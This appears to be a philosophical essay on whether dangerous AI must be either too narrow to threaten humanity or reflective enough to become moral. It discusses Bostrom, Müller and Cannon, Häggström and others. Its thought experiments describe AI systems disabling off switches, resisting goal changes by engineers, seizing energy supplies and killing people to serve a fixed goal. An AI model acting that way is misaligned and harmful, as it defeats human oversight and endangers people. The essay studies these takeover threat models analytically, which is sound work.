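# The dilemma that dangerous AI is either too narrow to threaten humanity or reflective enough to become moral

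## The argument for existential risk and the dilemma raised against it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction. Some writers also use the term for a permanent loss of human power over the future, even if people survive. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that includes any very large and lasting damage, whether or not humanity survives it. Philosophers who reject the best-known argument for existential risk from AI may still think that AI could be a catastrophic risk.

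Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces the worry about existential risk from AI to the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason for the worry. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also design better machines, and its successors would far surpass human intelligence.

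The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the modern argument to two premises and a conclusion:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it. Müller and Cannon call this the singularity claim.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This is the orthogonality thesis.
- Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

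Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the authors define "superintelligence" as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". When they put their paper up for discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a reader objected that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape human control. The authors replied that they had meant "would", but conceded that the argument might not need such a strong claim.

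### Intelligence and final goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only as a step towards a final goal. If someone learns Italian to read Dante, learning Italian is an instrumental goal and reading Dante is, in this example, the final one. Saying that an AI has goals need not imply that it has feelings or wishes. Häggström, a mathematician who defends the argument for existential risk, takes an AI's goal to be whatever the AI acts to achieve.

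According to the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". On this view, intelligence and final goals are like the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a position on one does not determine the position on the other.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but Bostrom takes no side on that. Bostrom argues that the man could still plan superbly, even if his plans included agony on Tuesdays, and that anyone trying to predict what an agent will do should care about how well it plans.

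The thesis is also only about which agents are possible. Bostrom allows that some combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also does not infer that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. If the thesis is true, though, we cannot assume that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would for that reason be too wise to do harm.

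### Why almost any goal could lead to conflict

If an AI's only final goal were to count the grains of sand on a beach, that goal would be odd but seemingly harmless. To show that such an AI could be dangerous, the argument needs a further claim, which Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. This thesis holds that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because those goals raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations.

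An agent with a final goal that lies some way in the future will usually be better placed to achieve it if the agent still exists by then, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It is also more likely to work towards the goal later if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, though a sensible agent drops instrumental goals when it learns that they no longer help. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything, including building things and protecting them, so the agent has a reason to acquire more of them. Bostrom argues on similar grounds that it has a reason to seek better technology and greater intelligence.

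The standard example is an AI whose one final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It need not be hostile to anyone. But people might switch it off or change its goal, and their bodies contain matter it could turn into paperclips. If it is powerful enough, both facts give it a reason to kill them. A modest target does not obviously help. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making just 32 paperclips, which makes them and then keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check makes it slightly more certain, so it never has a reason to stop as long as using extra resources has no downside for it and no alternative scores higher.

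Bostrom built on *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He argues that almost all of them will also protect their utility functions, the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes, from modification. He calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom finds the word misleading, because filing a tax return serves people with almost any aims, yet nobody has a *drive* to do it. Both allow exceptions to the rule that agents guard their goals. Omohundro mentions unusual systems that would alter their own utility functions, and Bostrom describes an agent that adopts keeping its commitments as a new final goal so that others will trust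 it enough to make deals.

Some philosophers dispute that an agent will seize power just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power might help with most goals, that agents might therefore seek it, and that they might seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, which does not follow from the first two. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

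This objection is strongest against agents with many goals. An AI with a single unlimited goal would have no other goal to weigh against gaining power, but Thorstad replies that nobody has yet given good reason to expect people to build and deploy such extreme agents. His challenge also leaves open the dilemma's central question of whether an AI able to threaten humanity would reflect on its goals. An AI with several final goals could refrain from seizing power because those goals conflict, without asking whether they were the right ones.

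### The dilemma in five premises

A person who noticed that she was about to destroy the world for the sake of a trivial task would, one hopes, stop and ask whether the task was worth it. Either an AI could ask itself that question or it could not, and there seems to be some comfort in both answers. Written out as an argument, the thought runs:

1. Any AI either can evaluate its final goals or cannot.
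2. An AI that cannot evaluate its final goals is too limited to threaten humanity's existence.
3. An AI that can evaluate its final goals will revise bad ones.
4. The goals that it ends up with will be moral.
5. An AI with moral goals is no threat to humanity's existence.

Therefore no AI threatens humanity's existence.

Premise 2 is the narrow horn of the dilemma, and premises 3 to 5 make up the reflective horn. None of the main authors in the debate defends all five. The full form is still worth having, because the conclusion does follow from it, and anyone who thinks AI dangerous therefore has to say which premise is false. (Strictly, the revision of bad goals also has to come in time. One participant in the *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* discussion imagined, without endorsing the idea, a superintelligence devoted to the board game Go that first stops to reflect some 30 million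 years after destroying all life.)

Premise 1 is a truism as worded, but it stops being one if paraphrased as "every AI is either narrow or reflective". A system is narrow if it can handle few kinds of task, and reflective, in the sense that matters here, if it can assess its own final goals. A chess program is narrow and unreflective, while a human adult is broad and reflective. But these definitions also allow a system that can do science, run companies, deceive people and build machines, yet cannot assess its final goals. Bostrom's definition of intelligence allows such a system too, because it mentions planning and means but not scrutiny of ends.

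"Narrow or reflective" therefore covers every case only if anything that lacks reflection is narrow, which restates premise 2. Premise 1 adds almost nothing by itself, and anyone who wants to rule out a capable but unreflective machine must argue for premise 2.

The ability to evaluate goals may also come in degrees. An AI might notice that two of its goals conflict, and rank them, without being able to ask whether either is worth having. Müller and Cannon themselves suspect a continuum, from strictly instrumental intelligence, which only finds means to given ends, through kinds of intelligence that can widen their view of a problem, to unlimited consideration of goals. The dilemma works only if an AI at any point on this continuum is either too limited to be dangerous or reflective enough to become good. If there is even a small gap between those two thresholds, an AI that falls within it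 could be dangerous without becoming good.

### What the main authors accept

Müller and Cannon come closest to defending the narrow horn. They doubt that purely instrumental intelligence could pose an existential risk, because a dangerous AI would need to look beyond its immediate task and see the wider picture, and they find no good reason why an AI able to do that should be unable to reflect on its goals. However, they mark the combination of instrumental intelligence and existential risk in their table only as "Inconsistent?", and they grant that a purely instrumental superintelligent agent is possible. Häggström rejects premise 2 because he thinks the argument for existential risk requires only instrumental intelligence.

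Müller and Cannon's conclusion is more modest than the dilemma. They argue that the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They think that the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are each true in its own sense, but that the two do not combine into a sound argument. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, and in the forum discussion they confirmed that they were only testing the best argument for existential risk, not trying to prove that there is none. Their paper ends by admitting that they could well be wrong somewhere. It also does not rule out the danger that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly.

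Premise 3 says that an AI able to evaluate its goals will revise bad ones. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes the boldest claim here. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argues that a general AI would reassess the goal its makers gave it and adopt whatever goal it came to regard as valid, a capacity he calls full autonomy. Müller and Cannon are more cautious. They expect a general intelligence to be able to reflect on its goals and possibly to revise them, and they ask anyone who disagrees to explain what would stop it. Bostrom and Häggström's reason for goal stability, given above, is one such explanation. An agent will normally judge a proposed change of goal by the goal it already has, and by that standard the change will usually look like a loss.

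Totschnig does not support premise 4. He predicts that an AI's goals would change, but not that they would change for the better, and he questions whether anyone can be confident that the principles an AI chose for itself would include respect for human beings. He concludes that the fear of an AI that relentlessly carries out an absurd instruction is unfounded, but so is the hope of a superhuman AI that stays under human command.

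A reason for premise 4 has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the tradition of Immanuel Kant. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Müller describes Kantian ethics as linking greater rationality to a better understanding of morality and a better ability to act on it. David Hume held instead that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, so an agent might know what is right and be indifferent to it. Bostrom notes that Hume's view can support the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis does not depend on it. A Kantian might also try to support the narrow horn by arguing that a system is not fully an agent if it cannot step back from its goals and ask whether they give it a reason to act.

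Even premise 5, that a moral AI would be no threat, is open to question. Müller and Cannon remark in passing that there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept them. They add that such an extinction might not harm anybody, and that they do not wish to advocate the position.

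## Müller and Cannon's charge that "intelligence" is used in two senses

Müller and Cannon object to how the argument for existential risk from AI combines its premises, not to either premise. Someone could similarly argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Both premises sound fine, but crows have black feathers. "Light" means "not heavy" in the first premise and "pale" in the second. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation, and Müller and Cannon think people make it with the word "intelligence" when they argue for existential risk.

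An argument that uses a vague word can still be valid if the word keeps the same meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon therefore have to show that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises.

### The evidence for two meanings

Their main evidence for the singularity claim is Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which compares a machine's cognitive performance with that of humans in nearly every domain. Müller and Cannon conclude that people who make this claim imagine a mind that has more of what ours has. Humans can reflect on their goals, so such a mind should be able to as well. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence.

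To show that the orthogonality thesis uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, Müller and Cannon can point to Bostrom's own use of the word. Legg and Hutter (2007) reached a similar definition in *Universal Intelligence*, drawing on many existing ones: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Müller and Cannon also quote Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which defines an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. None of these definitions requires the agent to consider whether its goals are good.

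Classical decision theory works the same way. It tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

An agent can get better at maximizing expected utility by thinking of more actions or by estimating the probabilities more accurately. But the utilities are inputs, and the calculation doesn't include any test of whether they are worth having, so the agent's goals stay the same however skilled it becomes. Müller and Cannon call this stability crucial for orthogonality. They also cite the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that people have neglected the possibility of updating utilities, since this is consistent with the formal theory. If he is right, goals are fixed because of how people have used the theory, not because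 the mathematics requires it.

This evidence is much stronger for the orthogonality thesis than for the singularity claim. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a machine performs and in how many domains, and he leaves open how the machine does it. The instrumental notion also includes breadth. Legg and Hutter wanted a concept that could apply to humans, dogs, flies and robots, without restricting it to particular environments or goals. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they say they are after "a very general and flexible capacity to succeed", rather than skill in one fixed and known environment. By that standard, a program that plays perfect chess but can do nothing else has very little intelligence, even of the instrumental kind.

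"General intelligence" can therefore mean competence in many domains, either alone or together with scrutiny of one's own goals. Müller and Cannon need the more demanding meaning. They have some support for it, because their critic Häggström agrees that ethics is one of the "domains of interest" and that a superintelligence must therefore be able to reason about ethics far better than humans can. But a system with that ability may not use it to change its own goals.

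Defenders of the orthogonality thesis had also noticed that the word "intelligence" could mislead. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which argues for the thesis, grants that the word has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" instead. Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" when stating the thesis because some philosophers use it to mean more than skill at finding means to ends.

### Why the premises do not combine

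Müller and Cannon mark the two meanings with subscripts, *g* for general and *i* for instrumental. Written out in words, their version of the argument becomes:

- AI with superhuman general intelligence is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
- Any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore AI that is superintelligent in both senses poses an existential risk for humanity.

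On this reading, both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because the singularity claim is about machines that can think about their goals, while the orthogonality thesis is only about skill at reaching goals. Machines that can think about their goals might drop the dangerous ones.

Müller and Cannon find it plausible that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but they point out that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part. An obvious objection is that whatever holds for instrumental intelligence must also hold for the general intelligence that includes it. I think an everyday comparison shows that Müller and Cannon are right.

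Skill at picking locks is as useful to a burglar as to a locksmith, so the skill alone does not limit what a person will do with it. The same person may also be able to imagine how a burgled family feels, and that ability might well limit what they do.

Häggström tries to reconcile the two senses by counting all intelligence as instrumental. He writes that he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. The word then has a single meaning in the argument, but this does not show what an AI with all those abilities would do. Thinking about ethics may help an AI predict people, and so serve its goal, but it might also lead the AI to question that goal.

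Müller and Cannon also consider the argument with one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they no longer find the orthogonality thesis credible, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they again doubt that such a narrow AI could threaten humanity, and the singularity claim looks weak instead.

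Müller and Cannon do not conclude that instrumental AI is safe. They call it "the main issue we actually face" and allow that its bad design or use might pose a catastrophic risk. In their view, the damage would not come from a superintelligence or a singularity, so the problem of controlling AI would be very different.

This is a large concession, because giving an AI a goal that its makers will regret is one way of designing it badly, and the paperclip story begins with that mistake. If such a system could cause a catastrophe, Müller and Cannon need to explain why the damage would stop short of human extinction.

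### Two repairs and their costs

Müller and Cannon then ask whether an extra assumption could rescue the argument. One candidate is relativism about goals, the view that no goal is really better than any other. If this were true, even a general intelligence would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, and the orthogonality thesis could hold for it too. They find relativism a natural view for anyone who sees intelligence as instrumental, because such a person would need a higher goal to judge one utility function better than another, and would then face the same question about that higher goal.

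Müller and Cannon object that a relativist who warns of existential risk can only mean that extinction is bad by the relativist's own ethics. It might be good by someone else's, and the two people could not even discuss who was right. They add that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption.

Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is highly sceptical of objective moral truths but discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. His position is stronger, because passengers on a ship can call an iceberg a risk and argue about how to avoid it without settling whether drowning is objectively bad.

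The orthogonality thesis may not need relativism. Bostrom argues that it could be true even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who understood them. An AI might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever other ability is needed to understand those facts.

The other possible repair is to assume moral insight without moral motivation, so that an AI might realise that its goals are wrong and not be moved to change them. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who assumes this must answer whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, whether there could be a superintelligent AI without motivation, and whether such an AI would be an existential risk. They also think that this repair, unlike relativism, would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

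Two of their three questions miss the target. Nobody fears an AI with no motivation at all. The AI in the paperclip story is highly motivated, only not by morality. Nor does this repair replace the orthogonality thesis, since an AI that knows its goal is wrong and pursues it anyway would be an example of great intelligence combined with a bad final goal. Their question about insight without motivation is a serious one, though some philosophers think the answer is yes, among them Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

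### The argument without the word "intelligence"

If an argument depends on a double meaning, it should fall apart once the ambiguous word is gone. The argument for existential risk does not:

1. People may well build AI systems that are good enough at science, engineering, planning and persuasion to overpower humanity.
2. Being that good at those things does not guarantee that a system's final goals are harmless.
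3. Therefore people may well build AI systems that could overpower humanity, with no guarantee that their goals are harmless.

Both premises are about the same abilities, so no equivocation remains. Anyone who still objects to the argument on Müller and Cannon's grounds must deny premise 2, by claiming that the abilities needed to overpower humanity bring reflection with them and that reflection reliably leads to harmless goals. That may be true, but it is a claim about what AI systems would be like, and analysing the word "intelligence" cannot establish it. Dung similarly reads Müller and Cannon as accepting one version of the orthogonality thesis but rejecting the version that the argument for existential risk requires.

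Their analysis still shows that the orthogonality thesis may not be enough to defend premise 2. Bostrom's case for the thesis is about skill at prediction and planning, so it supports premise 2 only if skills of that kind are enough to overpower humanity. If overpowering humanity also takes some ability that shapes an agent's goals, premise 2 needs a separate defence.

Müller came close to this restatement himself when he and Cannon discussed their paper with readers on LessWrong. He offered a more formal version of the argument:

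1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that (a) is out of human control and (b) can have any goals, then there is an existential risk for humanity from AI.
2. There is a realistic prospect of such an AI.
3. Therefore there is an existential risk for humanity from AI.

This argument is valid. Müller worried that no single system could meet both conditions. To meet (a) in a way that threatens humanity, a system would have to be able to take a wider view of its problem, but to meet (b), he thought, it would have to be unable to reflect on its goals. He wondered whether the argument would work only if "intelligent" had two meanings, but he concluded that premise 2 is doubtful. That is a better objection than the paper's charge that the argument is invalid.

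But condition (b) allows the AI to reflect. Müller wrote in the discussion that, on his and Cannon's interpretation, the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent cannot even consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. A reader replied that agents can consider anything without being moved by it. This reading fits Bostrom's wording, which is about the final goals an agent can have rather than what it can think about. An AI that reflected on its goals for years and still kept a bad one would be a case of orthogonality. So a conflict arises only if reflection would change the goal for the better.

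Other readers looked for counterexamples. One proposed AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of an agent that would need too much computation for anyone to build. The reader thought it unambiguously superintelligent, with goals that would never change. Another participant replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, and Müller and Cannon say that systems like it cannot revise them. The example shows that an agent could in theory have both enormous skill and a fixed goal, which Müller and Cannon had already granted, but it is weak evidence about machines that people could build.

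One reader made a stronger case by pointing to human beings. Adolf Hitler, the mathematician Andrew Wiles and a Buddhist seeking nirvana are all generally intelligent, and each could pursue a very different goal for many years. People who can reflect on their goals evidently don't all end up with the same ones, and some do terrible harm.

### Possible goals and likely goals

In one respect, the restated argument assumes less than the orthogonality thesis, which covers more or less every level of intelligence and every final goal. The argument needs only some harmful goals to be possible at the level where an AI could overpower humanity. If very capable AIs always abandoned absurd goals like paperclip-making on reflection, that would count against the orthogonality thesis, but an AI devoted to the supremacy of one nation might still keep its goal and be extremely dangerous. The level needed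 to overpower humanity may also be lower than superintelligence. Dung finds it plausible that an AI could do so if it surpassed humans only in some strategically important domains.

In another respect the argument needs more. The orthogonality thesis says which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a risk worth acting on has to be reasonably likely. As a rough calculation:

probability of catastrophe from harmful goals = probability that people build an AI able to overpower humanity × probability that such an AI has harmful goals × probability that an AI with both causes a catastrophe

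As far as the orthogonality thesis goes, the probability of harmful goals could be one in a million or close to one.

It is easy to move from "harmful goals are possible" to "harmful goals are fairly likely", and then to "intelligence is no guide to goals", partly because many people hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) first describes the orthogonality thesis as the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. It then infers that, if the thesis is correct, we should expect no correlation between a machine's intelligence and how well its goals match our values. That does not follow, because two traits can occur in almost any combination and still be correlated, as adult height and weight are.

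Even if most possible goals would be bad for humans, it also doesn't follow that an AI's goals will probably be bad. That would follow if AI systems got their goals at random. But most possible arrangements of steel would not hold up a road, and most bridges stand because engineers choose the arrangement. AI developers likewise have a reason to avoid goals that would get them killed. Whether they could reliably give an AI the goals they intend is an engineering question that the orthogonality thesis doesn't resolve.

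Bostrom does comment on which goals are likely. He thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If so, harmful goals become more likely, but this is a separate claim, and he made it in 2012, before developers trained AI systems on vast amounts of human writing. He also says an AI's goals might be predictable if its designers succeed in giving it the goal they chose, or if engineers copy a human brain and the copy inherits that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them.

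More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward. Dung argues that engineers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they specify, with exceptions such as rewards that come too rarely. If they specify the reward badly, the system may become very good at something pointless. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because that earned points. In such systems, the level of skill does little to limit what they can aim at. Dung leaves open whether this would also be true of a system that could handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, which is where Müller and Cannon expect it to fail.

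Müller and Cannon could defeat the argument for existential risk without refuting the orthogonality thesis, because the dispute is about likelihood. Dung considers the suggestion that an AI learning to be superintelligent would normally learn to be moral along the way. A superintelligence would then very likely, though not necessarily, be moral. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but Dung acknowledges that it would undermine arguments for existential risk.

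Häggström defends the conclusion by counting any probability above zero as a risk. We cannot be certain that a superintelligent AI would discover an objective morality and follow it, so some risk remains. This works as a defence of the literal conclusion, but almost anything is a risk by that standard. Häggström knows that "nonzero" suggests "tiny", and says he estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%. He relies on his book *Tänkande maskiner* for that figure, not on his reply to Müller and Cannon.

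Müller asked on LessWrong what a valid argument would look like and suggested that it might involve a "sufficient probability" of high risk from instrumental intelligence. Dung's own conclusion has roughly that form. He thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is significant if superintelligence is likely and giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and he calls both strong assumptions.

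## Whether an AI that never questions its goals could threaten humanity

By 2021 computer programs could beat any human at chess and Go, and nobody thought this put humanity in danger. Müller and Cannon ask why programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero were not dangerous, even though they were already superhuman at finding means to a given end. A program that only chose better and better moves would presumably never threaten anyone, so a dangerous AI must have something these programs lacked. Müller and Cannon's account of what the programs lacked gives the best support for the narrow horn of the dilemma, which says that an AI unable to question its final goals could not threaten humanity's existence.

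### The frame problem

The frame problem, in the broad sense that Müller and Cannon have in mind, is the problem of specifying what is relevant in a given situation. (The term first referred to a narrower puzzle in logic, about how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged.) A robot making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen should check whether there is water in the kettle and ignore the colour of the walls. If somebody has left a passport leaning against the kettle, the passport matters too. Nobody could list in advance everything that might matter in every kitchen, yet people usually notice the right things without effort. An agent's frame is the set of things it treats as relevant to the problem it is solving.

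A chess program doesn't face this problem, because its programmers have fixed its frame to the 64 squares, the pieces and the rules. Müller and Cannon point out that it has no information about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like and what limits its own workings. It can't plan to bribe its opponent, because its calculations include nothing about people or money. Faster hardware would improve its moves but give it no more information about the world.

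An AI must therefore be able to widen its frame to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon regard this ability as an important feature of general intelligence and quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in 1979 that intelligence can always "jump out of the task which it is performing" and survey what it has done. So they doubt that such an AI would be unable to consider its own goals.

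They also worry about what a wide frame would contain. An AI that was superhumanly good at achieving its goals in the real world would seem to need to understand people, including their intentions and how they think ethically about goals. It would be odd if a machine understood all that and still behaved as if it had no common sense. But understanding how other people think about ethics is different from thinking that way oneself. An advertiser, for example, may know which pictures make parents feel guilty and use them without feeling any guilt.

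### The chess computer, the coffee robot and the general

Müller and Cannon take their main example from a 2014 paper by Omohundro, who imagines a computer with the goal of maximising its chess performance. The computer first improves itself. It then works out that more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would help it reach its goal, and that it has to survive. In Müller and Cannon's version, it might go on to study its opponents' psychology to weaken their play, and finally conclude that the safest course is to redirect all energy supplies to itself or to kill everyone.

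They argue that the computer becomes an existential risk because it can step out of the frame of chess moves and consider the wider picture. That seems right. But at every step in the story, what the computer considers depends on whether it would improve the computer's chess. It considers electricity, for example, because chess computers run on it. The computer takes in more facts without changing its standard for which ones are relevant.

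In Müller and Cannon's human example, an adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. She might even feel obliged to stop playing and attend to something more important. She has noticed more than a chess program would, but she has also considered other things she cares about, which can outweigh winning.

"Widening the frame" can therefore mean taking in more facts that bear on a goal, or taking in more goals. Omohundro's computer becomes dangerous just by taking in more facts. It would need another goal, or some doubt about the one it has, before it had any reason to spare its opponents. (Even the adult may not have questioned a final goal. If she was playing for the child's sake all along, winning was never her final goal.)

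Stuart Russell argues that the makers of a coffee-fetching robot need not build in a wish to survive, because the robot would realise that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Müller and Cannon reply that a robot able to *realise* this has widened the range of things it considers, which seems to allow it to reflect on its goals too.

The robot does have to think about a goal here, but only about an instrumental one. Suppose that it is choosing between going straight to the coffee machine and first disabling its own off switch. In simplified form, its calculation is:

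probability of delivering the coffee = probability that nobody switches the robot off × probability that it delivers the coffee if it stays on

A robot that maximizes its chance of fetching coffee will disable its off switch if this makes it more likely to stay on and hardly lowers its chance of fetching the coffee while it is on. To work this out, the robot needs a model of the world that includes itself, which a chess program doesn't have, but it doesn't need any view about whether coffee is worth fetching. Häggström likewise says that a superintelligent AI would very likely reflect on its instrumental goals, since working out which ones to pursue is a hallmark of intelligence. Müller and Cannon's argument, however, requires the AI to reflect on its final goals.

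Müller and Cannon's last example compares a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem of fighting and staying alive remains more or less the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. She may realise that it is better to withdraw and lose the battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon say that if we describe both as "just problem solving", we miss the difference between doing well within one frame and working out which of many frames fits.

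This difference explains why AlphaZero was harmless, but the general in this example never questions the war. She gives up a battle, an instrumental goal, because her further goal of winning the war requires it. To question that further goal, she would have to ask whether her side ought to win. Many generals never asked themselves that, and they were no less dangerous to the other side than those who did.

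### Whether the line is arbitrary

Müller and Cannon could accept all this and still ask why an AI like the general, which can realise what is relevant, would not also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

Müller and Cannon think the view they are attacking draws an arbitrary line between the thoughts an AI could and could not have. Their example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. On this view, the AI could think that it should rob a bank and bribe its human opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. But it supposedly could not think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

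I don't think the line is arbitrary, because what is relevant depends on the goal. The money in the bank is relevant to winning because it would pay for the bribe. The dishonour of bribery is irrelevant to winning unless the opponent is likely to take offence at the offer, and then the AI needs only to predict the offence. An AI that sorted its thoughts by their usefulness for winning at Go would draw the line roughly where Müller and Cannon say there is no reason to draw it.

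Häggström also doesn't accept that the ethical thoughts would be inaccessible. He distinguishes being able to consider whether a claim is true from being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider anything that humans can, including whether some things matter more than Go, but it might not conclude that they do. Dung similarly says that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goals but might have no motive to change them, for the reason given by the goal-preservation argument.

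The dilemma sorts AIs by whether they *can* evaluate their final goals. An AI that could but never did would count as reflective, but it would behave like one that lacked the ability. The claim that an AI without this ability is too narrow to threaten humanity is plausible only if a dangerous AI would need to evaluate its final goals to do the damage. If it wouldn't, an AI without the ability could do the same damage.

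Häggström argues that an AI could threaten humanity without ever questioning its goals. In his examples, all of the paperclip-maximising AI's reasoning serves to make paperclips, so instrumental intelligence is enough. This argument is more convincing than his broader suggestion that all intelligence is instrumental, because it requires only that the reasoning used in a takeover serve some goal.

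But Häggström's examples are thought experiments, in which he can give the AI whatever abilities he likes. They don't show whether people could build a machine that was good at widening its frame but had no inclination to judge its goals. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to what is relevant to knowledge and learning to respond to what is relevant to ethics may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's ethical sensitivity without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems.

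Railton's idea would support the narrow horn better than Müller and Cannon's examples do, because it describes how the two abilities could be linked. He supports it partly with evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, but an AI may learn very differently from humans. Psychopaths can also do great harm despite their deficits.

### Five grades of thinking about goals

In a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about systems with three capacities. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

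Omohundro's chess computer begins to acquire strategic awareness when it starts to think about controlling the electricity supply. None of the three capacities includes evaluating final goals. Dung thinks it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity by surpassing humans in only some domains. If so, ethics need not be one of them, and the argument that a superintelligence must by definition be superb at ethics would not rule out the threat.

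Müller and Cannon could reply that a list of capacities doesn't show that they can occur without others. To see what the two sides disagree about, it helps to separate five grades of thinking about goals. The ordering is mine, and none of these authors proposes it:

1. **Finding means within a task.** A chess program chooses good moves and can do nothing else.
2. **Moving between tasks and frames for a fixed goal.** The coffee robot disables its off switch, and the general gives up a battle to win the war.
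3. **Representing one's own goals and foreseeing the effect of changing them.** An AI predicts that it will make fewer paperclips if engineers give it a different goal.
4. **Judging final goals by an independent standard.** A general asks whether the war is worth winning, and does not answer by working out what would help to win it.
5. **Kantian reflective agency.** An agent steps back from its impulses and goals, asks whether they give it a reason to act, and acts on the answer.

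An AI may consider changing its final goal only because the change would serve that goal, which can look like moral reflection. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, devoted to preserving ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a mountain in Sweden. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips and promptly rewrites its final goal. Most people would call this a change for the better, but the maximiser never judged that ecosystems matter more than paperclips.

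An AI that can only work out how to do one task is not a threat by itself, though it could contribute to a disaster. A program that only designs molecules might help someone make a weapon, but that person would do all the planning the program can't do.

The examples suggest that an AI starts to become dangerous in its own right when it can move between frames very well in pursuit of a fixed goal. An AI that could also represent its own goals would be harder to control. Without that ability, it couldn't foresee the effects of being given a new goal, so it might let engineers correct it even if it resisted being switched off. But it might also learn from experience that it tends to make fewer paperclips after engineers visit, and resist them for that reason. The chess computer and the coffee robot become a problem without judging their final goals by an independent standard, let alone exercising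 Kantian reflective agency.

So the narrow horn is true only if any AI good enough at moving between frames to threaten humanity must also be able to judge its final goals. I doubt that claim, but thought experiments can't refute it. AI systems also don't have to acquire these abilities in the order of the list. A language model that has learned from human writing might write a decent essay on whether a war is just and then lose track of a simple plan.

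### The Hugging Face incident

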